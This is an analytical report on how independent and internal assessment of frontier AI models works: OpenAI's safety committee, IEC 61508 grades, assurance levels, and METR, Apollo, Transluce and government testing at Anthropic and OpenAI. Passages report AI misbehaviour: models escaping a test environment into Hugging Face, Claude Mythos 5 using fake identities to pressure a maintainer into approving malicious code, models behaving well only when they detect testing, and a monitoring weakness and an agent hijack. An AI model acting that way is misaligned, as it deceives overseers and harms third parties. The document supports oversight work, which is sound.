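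Briefings from management help the committee more when the chief executive has overruled the SAG than when the SAG has missed a danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 unsafe models come up for release. The SAG recognises the danger in 70, and the chief executive follows its advice on 60 of those. The other 40 models reach the committee. For ten of them, the SAG's records contain an objection, and the committee could ask why the chief executive rejected it. For the other 30, the SAG found no serious problem. Part-time directors could catch many of the ten by reading the records carefully, but they would probably need their own experts to catch many of the 30.

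Paragraph 13 offers a way to get those experts. The company must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the foundation could fix the committee's apparent lack of staff without the company's consent. But most of the directors who would decide how much to demand also sit on the company's board. Staff on loan from the company might also hesitate to criticise people they would later work for again.

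The committee also depends on the company maintaining effective safety teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who then appealed to the SSC and the SAG in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute with the company, but if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the committee may hear less about problems that management has missed or played down. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach but doesn't require the company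 to pass those reports to the SSC. A private channel to Kolter or Christiano would help, since neither votes on the company's board.

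## How independent assessment differs from internal review

Most people who can stop a release, including the members of OpenAI's safety committee, rely largely on company staff for their evidence. An outside assessor can give them a second opinion. But companies use the word "independent" for very different arrangements, from a government laboratory with its own budget to a consultant whom the company chose, paid and briefed for only a few hours.

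### Six tests of independence

Suppose a developer wants an assessment of the filter that stops its model from answering questions about weapons. How far to trust the result depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays, who decides what the assessment should answer, what the assessor may see, who may publish the findings, and what happens if they are bad.

A company that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues note that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they propose standard contract terms to make it harder. Payment creates a similar problem, because even an assessor on a fixed fee may want next year's contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an AI assessor would struggle to stay below such a limit with so few frontier developers to work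 for. Someone other than the company could pay the assessor, an arrangement that researchers have tested in a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India.

If the company decides what assessors examine, their findings can be accurate but useless. For example, it might ask them to check whether its filter blocks 500 particular questions in English when the filter is weak in French. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry if they find something worrying.

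Assessors' access ranges from the public chatbot to the model's internal workings, its training records and the staff who built it. Assessors also need some privacy, because a company that keeps their test questions could train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to do this without the assessor's consent.

Before publication, a company can reasonably ask the assessor to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. If the company can also suppress whole reports, the public will tend to see only the favourable ones.

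The effect of an unfavorable finding depends more on the assessor's power than on her independence. An impartial assessor makes little difference if the company can ignore her and launch anyway. Her finding has more effect if it goes to the board or a regulator, or if the company has promised to delay the release until it fixes the problem.

The table shows how four common arrangements usually fare, although the details vary between companies.

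| Test | Product team's own tests | Separate internal safety team | Internal audit | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Head of the product | Senior management | The board, often with management's advice | Usually the company, sometimes a government |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | The company, ideally from a budget the board approves | Usually the company, sometimes a government or donor |
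| Who sets the questions? | The team | The safety team, within the company's framework | The head of audit, in a plan the board approves | The assessor and the company, by negotiation |
| What can the assessor see? | Nearly everything about its own product | Whatever the product team shares or must share | In principle, any record in the company | Whatever the company allows, often only the public product |
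| Who may publish? | The company | The company | The company | Depends on the contract |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The team decides | Senior management decides, unless the safety team has a stop power | The board can order changes | Depends on the contract, the company's policy or the law |

An internal auditor who can open any file and take the findings to the board may be more useful than an outside consultant who can test only the public product and whose report the company can suppress. But the auditor is an employee, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

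### Policy, measurements and safety

An assessor may be asked to judge whether the company followed its own policy, whether its measurements are right, or whether the system is safe enough. A company can follow its policy and measure correctly but still release a dangerous system.

Suppose a developer's policy requires its weapons filter to block 99% of a set of 1,000 dangerous questions. Staff run the test, the filter blocks 990 of them, and the safety officer signs the release. A reviewer who checks compliance finds the test report and the signature, both dated before the launch, and passes the company. A second assessor repeats the test, gets the same result, and confirms the measurement.

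A third assessor considers an attacker who keeps trying after a refusal. If he reworded his question 200 times, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, he would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. The filter would barely slow him down unless the company noticed the refusals and closed his account. The company broke no rules and reported accurate numbers, but its policy set the wrong standard.

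Some real policies have the same weakness. Under xAI's limit on dishonesty, for instance, a compliance reviewer would have to pass a model that was dishonest almost half the time. A company can also make compliance easier by relaxing its policy, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the time allowed between tests after a breach.

Compliance is still worth checking, because a company that breaks its own promises on testing may well be careless elsewhere. It is also the easiest of the three judgements to defend, since the reviewer can point to a rule and a record. To decide whether a system is safe enough, an assessor has to judge how much risk the public should bear, which a technical expert has no special authority to settle.

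### How engineering standards grade independence

Engineers faced these problems long before AI companies did. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It distinguishes an audit, which checks whether the safety procedures are suitable and followed, from an assessment, which evaluates how safe the system is.

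An early text of the standard (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 1997) defined three grades of independence for assessors. An *independent person* is separate from the work and not directly responsible for it, but may share a manager with the people she checks. An *independent department* is separate from the departments that did the work. An *independent organisation* has separate management and resources.

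The required grade rises with the possible harm. For the design of the electronics, the grade depends on the system's safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 on which each step up allows roughly a tenth as many dangerous failures. For most other stages of a project, it depends on what would happen if the system failed. Both scales set the same minimum grades.

| Typical harm if the system fails | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence |
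|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Organisation |

Where the table allows two grades, the higher one suits designs that are new, complex or unlike anything the company has built before. In the 1997 text, the table's grades were strong recommendations, and a company could choose a lower one if it explained why. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's summary of the 2010 edition, describes them as minimum requirements.

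Frontier models are new, complex and hardly standardised, and OpenAI's framework covers harms that include thousands of deaths. IEC 61508 wasn't written for such models, but by analogy they would need assessment by an independent organisation. None of the company frameworks described so far requires such an organisation's approval before a release.

The standard doesn't always require an outsider, however. IEC accepts a company's own specialists as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. But a small firm may have to hire an outsider just to find an independent person. Assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. They recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and must make an assessment before the hazard is present. The managers responsible for safety must also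 approve the assessment plan, so the assessors don't fully control the questions they ask.

Independence doesn't guarantee a thorough assessment. According to Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, one or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two on interviews and the site visit, and they spot-check the main documents instead of reading them all. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) adds that many companies discover late in a project that their assessors aren't independent enough, sometimes because the assessors have already joined the delivery team. Intertek sells outside assessments, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but any company that discovered the problem late would have to choose between a delay and a weaker check.

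A third edition of the standard is close to publication. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. In the 2025 draft, available through iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a binding annex sets minimum independence for routine checks and final testing as well as for audits and assessments.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, Article 6* (2013), a railway assessment body must judge both whether a company managed its risks suitably and whether the results are suitable. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2022), a body that assesses signalling equipment must have accreditation or official recognition, so someone has also checked the assessor.

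The assessor may still work for the company. The legal definition, quoted in the agency's *Assessment body* entry, covers an "external or internal" individual or organisation. Bodies that certify rail equipment must accept an assessor's findings on certain safety requirements, regardless of the assessor's type of independence. The agency's *Clarification Note on the acceptance by a NoBo of the results* describes recurring problems getting certifiers to accept assessors' reports. According to the engineering institution IET, Britain's Network Rail has three levels of assessment, with more depth and independence for riskier products, and reserves the third level for accredited suppliers.

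British guidance also explains why assessors shouldn't help fix the problems they find. According to the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), the assessor judges whether the safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. In the filter example, this would include judging whether 99% was good enough. An assessor who recommends a repair then has a stake in its success, so the guidance advises companies to get help with repairs from a separate consultant.

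Under UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but need not come from outside the company. The assessor mainly checks that the argument is complete and that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence, while experts on the development team judge whether the technical substance is convincing.

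For example, a safety case might claim that a car detects pedestrians at night and cite 200 test drives. The independent assessor would check that the test report exists and supports the claim, while the developer's own experts would decide whether 200 drives were enough. Those experts probably know the technology best, but they also have the most to gain from approving it. A complete, traceable argument at least makes weaknesses easier for others to find. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* reproduces the standard's scope, which describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. UL revised the provisions on external and independent assessment in the second edition, published in March 2022.

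### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. At the lowest level, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, while at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
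|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to uncover; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; test logs, decision records, staff interviews and some of the model's internals | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
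| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, staff and relevant records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

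They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

The rules on independence also tighten at each level. Auditors at AAL-1 must disclose their conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits an auditor's reliance on any one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement. Unlike IEC 61508, the proposal doesn't tie each level to a particular amount of harm, so a developer could argue that its models need only the lowest level.

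Even several million dollars a year is little for a company of Anthropic's size. Engineers' time and the risk of leaks are likely to be bigger obstacles. Speed is also an obstacle, because if major models arrive roughly every 110 days, a four-month audit could end after the successor's launch.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to withdraw a favourable finding when the facts behind it change. They warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one system but wrong about the company. An auditor might find the public chatbot well protected and never learn about a more dangerous model that staff use internally. The company might loosen a filter a week after the test, combine two safe components into an unsafe product, or guard its product carefully but leave the model's weights easy to steal. The OpenAI models that broke into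 Hugging Face illustrate the danger of overlooking internal models, because an audit of public products alone would not have covered the test environment they escaped from.

Some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could gain business from it, including METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier developers' models. Their argument may still be right, but this is a reason to want evidence that the more expensive levels find problems that cheaper ones miss. The proposal does not compare what the levels find at AI companies.

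### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest proposal. An outsider would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and another AI company, G42, had already committed to such reviews.

In the minimal version of independent assessment, one of the four largest accounting firms would read public documents and organisation charts whenever the company asked. The company would announce only that a review had taken place, and a bad result wouldn't delay any of its activities. A middle version would add staff interviews, a firm that tests AI models, and an overall result published every year. In the most comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts would also examine working records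 and computer systems, and the company would publish a summary. In both larger versions, the company would delay certain activities until it complied in key areas.

The minimal version, an announcement that an accounting firm had visited, would tell the public almost nothing and might mislead people who took it for a clean result. The promise to delay makes the larger versions much stronger because it links the review to the power to stop. The company would still choose which activities and rules counted, so it should choose them before it knows the result.

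Vague frameworks make compliance hard to check. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer missed a "relevant" decision if nobody has defined "relevant". Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. If the company writes the list, it can interpret the hard passages in its favour, so the reviewer should at least have to agree to the list.

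Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They also note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but may censor themselves if they fear their comments will get back to their bosses. Confidential interviews would help, but a reviewer who reports only to executives may hear little that the executives don't already know.

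Giving outside reviewers access creates a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although it covered outside firms in general, not just reviewers. Companies can limit the risk by having reviewers read sensitive files on the premises and logging what they open. Banks and cloud providers already use these precautions, so a company that refuses all access on grounds of secrecy should explain why they wouldn't work for it.

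### Combining insiders and outsiders

An internal safety team can test a model while engineers are still training it, repeat the test after each change, and report a fault the same day. It can also read confidential records without creating a new route for leaks.

Outside assessors can be more candid than internal reviewers, because the people they criticise don't decide their promotions. They may also notice assumptions that a close-knit team has stopped questioning, and those who work with several developers can see when one has weaker safeguards than the rest. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These cases show that outside testing can improve a model, but not that a developer would accept an expensive delay because an outsider recommended it.

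Other companies are also more likely to believe an outside assessor than a developer's internal reviewers. For example, if Anthropic is to delay a model because its competitors have contained the risk from theirs, it needs to believe that they have done so. A report from an assessor with full access might convince it when a competitor's own assurance probably wouldn't.

An internal team can run every test while an outside assessor repeats a random sample, which she chooses only after the company has submitted its results. Suppose the company ran 100 tests and misreported five. If the assessor repeated 20 of them, she would have about a 68% chance of catching at least one misreported result, and if she repeated 40, about 93%. Repeating a sample takes much less work than repeating every test, and staff who don't know which results she will check have a reason to report all of them accurately.

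A random sample of the company's existing tests can't include one that nobody thought to run. An outside assessor therefore also needs time to design and run her own tests, and the right to question the company's thresholds. If she helps repair a safeguard, someone else should assess the repair.

The internal and independent reports should both go to the safety officer and the board before the release decision, with any disagreement left in. Brundage and colleagues would let the company respond to the independent assessor's draft, and would record its objections alongside the assessor's answers. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could do better by refusing access than by letting the assessor find it.

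## Outside assessments of AI companies in practice

By late 2026, a few outside groups had examined internal records at Anthropic and OpenAI or had agreements to do so. They had found errors in company reports and weaknesses in safeguards, but none could stop a release.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Under its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, meaning that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report omits too much.

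Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, even one that doesn't meet those conditions. The review may be private, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether it is.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers must have no ties to the company and need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and in how such tests can mislead. For example, a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Requiring the trust's approval makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient reviewer, although the company still proposes the candidates.

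Anthropic sends reviewers a nearly complete report and may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It sends the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report by then, so the review comes too late to influence their approval. Anthropic hopes to have the review done before the board and the trust read the report, and may eventually require this.

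The reviewers judge the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They cannot reveal confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The yearly outside check on Anthropic's procedures is separate from these reviews, but it could show whether the company sent a report to its reviewers on time.

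### METR's earlier reviews

Anthropic has invited outside reviews of its risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

Some later reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section of Anthropic's February risk report arguing that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

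That section relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone.

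METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that it had automated any key field. But some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release. Anthropic's conclusion may have been right without being adequately supported at the time.

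METR expected Anthropic to correct the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's section also relied heavily on internal evidence that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR has also compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside the companies' control. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. It could not make that statement about its next major assessment of Anthropic.

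### How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

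The assessors saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the assessors neither requested nor received permission to try those models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, though METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

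These figures do not show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which is a pace of progress twice what it would have been without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied it by about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives about 2.1, which is above the threshold.

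Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

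Anthropic said the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because a research method that doubles one company's speed could make a race between companies more dangerous. But METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor with the same access could tell readers whether they interpreted the evidence differently, without revealing it to competitors.

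Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as the company's RSO. According to older accounts, he had handed the job to Jared Kaplan, so he may have taken it back.

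Midway through the project, Anthropic also limited what METR examined by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result.

METR disclosed pressures on its independence. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

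### The dispute over the August risk report

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second document about Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using the private report's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

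Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could not tell whether it meant 1.97 or 1.2. METR had the private version, so it could point this out without revealing the evidence behind the estimate. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

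### Whether external review became mandatory

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The day before, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

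The announcement doesn't appear to have made an external review mandatory immediately. The requirement applies to heavily redacted risk reports that cover a highly capable model, and Zinner found no risk report newer than August's on Anthropic's policy page. The company must publish its next one by February 2027, and whether it needs a review depends on which models it covers and how much the company redacts.

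The policy's wording could cause an argument before then. It describes a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic can meet the threshold through the pace of progress across all its models. One could therefore argue that all the company's leading models became highly capable on 10 November. Anthropic could reply that it expects to reach the necessary pace only with models it hasn't built yet. The RSO has authority to interpret the policy, so he would probably make the first ruling.

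Another passage lists outside review of risk reports among Anthropic's plans for when it meets this threshold, and doesn't make heavy redactions a condition for that review. But a footnote describes the list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so it probably doesn't create a separate duty.

The amended filing also dropped an earlier public statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, though this doesn't show that the company has since designated one. The trust could avoid the dispute by requesting a review of the next report.

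### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records.

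METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

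Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December, in which it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the terms. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any additional access. It takes no payment and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

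Under that last restriction, Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers. It will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the nonprofit board committee that can halt a release, and it can take disputes there too. The committee would therefore get evidence from outside the company's chain of command.

### Critics of OpenAI's programme

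OpenAI's critics argue that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow areas to investigate, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

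Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This makes it hard for an engineer to tell Apollo in confidence that a manager has buried a test result. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

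OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

Both sides may be right, since an assessor can have deep access to a narrow part of the company. Such access is enough to show a problem, because a single clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor would prove it, but ruling out problems requires a much wider search. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion about the models or the safeguards.

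Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but agreed that it didn't meet the September pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thought that was plausible, but he worried that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger commitment. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

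### Anthropic's embedded programme

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

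According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

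These terms look better than those of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. How much better they are will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. If METR's next report on the pace of research is as heavily redacted as the last one, the new terms will have changed little for readers.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main restriction |
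|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Tools like those of internal risk assessors; conversations with staff | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Covert behaviour against developers | Selected models and records; approved staff | Staff comments need confirmation before publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Covers only the selected run |
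| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of alignment tests | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | No publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Its own analysis platform | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose work if its evaluators' findings kept a popular model off the market. Accenture has experience of how companies use AI in practice, which many research groups lack, but its findings would be more convincing if a body without that commercial interest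 checked some of them.

Expertise matters as well as access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the importance of skilled evaluators and repeatable tests. Outsiders cannot easily repeat a test that uses an unreleased model and confidential data.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority, because a bank inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report what it finds.

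### Testing by government institutes

Governments also test models, sometimes before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ technical staff who look for dangerous abilities and try to get around safeguards. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI and AISI later tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their launches.

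The developer gets the results first so that it can fix problems. The institutes published reports on both models, and companies sometimes summarise government tests in their own release documents. Outsiders depend on what the institutes and companies decide to publish. Some findings about weapons or cyberattacks would be dangerous to publish in full.

These early arrangements were voluntary, and neither institute could block a release. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator or certify systems as safe. A serious warning from a government tester could still influence a company, if only because a company that ignored it would have to explain itself to officials if something went wrong.

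Government tests have led to fixes in AI products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. When combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of learning about them. CAISI had received early access to the product but found the flaws after its release. Britain's AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the company used the results to strengthen them.

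Testing can create risks of its own. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Outside testers need to be able to halt their own experiments, even if they have no power to block a release.

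### Influence without a stop power

No embedded assessor or external reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI has veto power. Transluce comes closest, because its unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But Transluce's terms don't require the committee to respond, or OpenAI to delay a launch while the committee reads the findings. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and approve the reviewer, but it can normally refuse to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

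Outside findings have changed reports and safeguards. After criticizing Anthropic, METR expected the company to publish a revised text. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified the repairs. Brundage and colleagues give examples of faults that developers fixed after government tests and before release, which are the clearest sign that outsiders have improved the systems released to the public.

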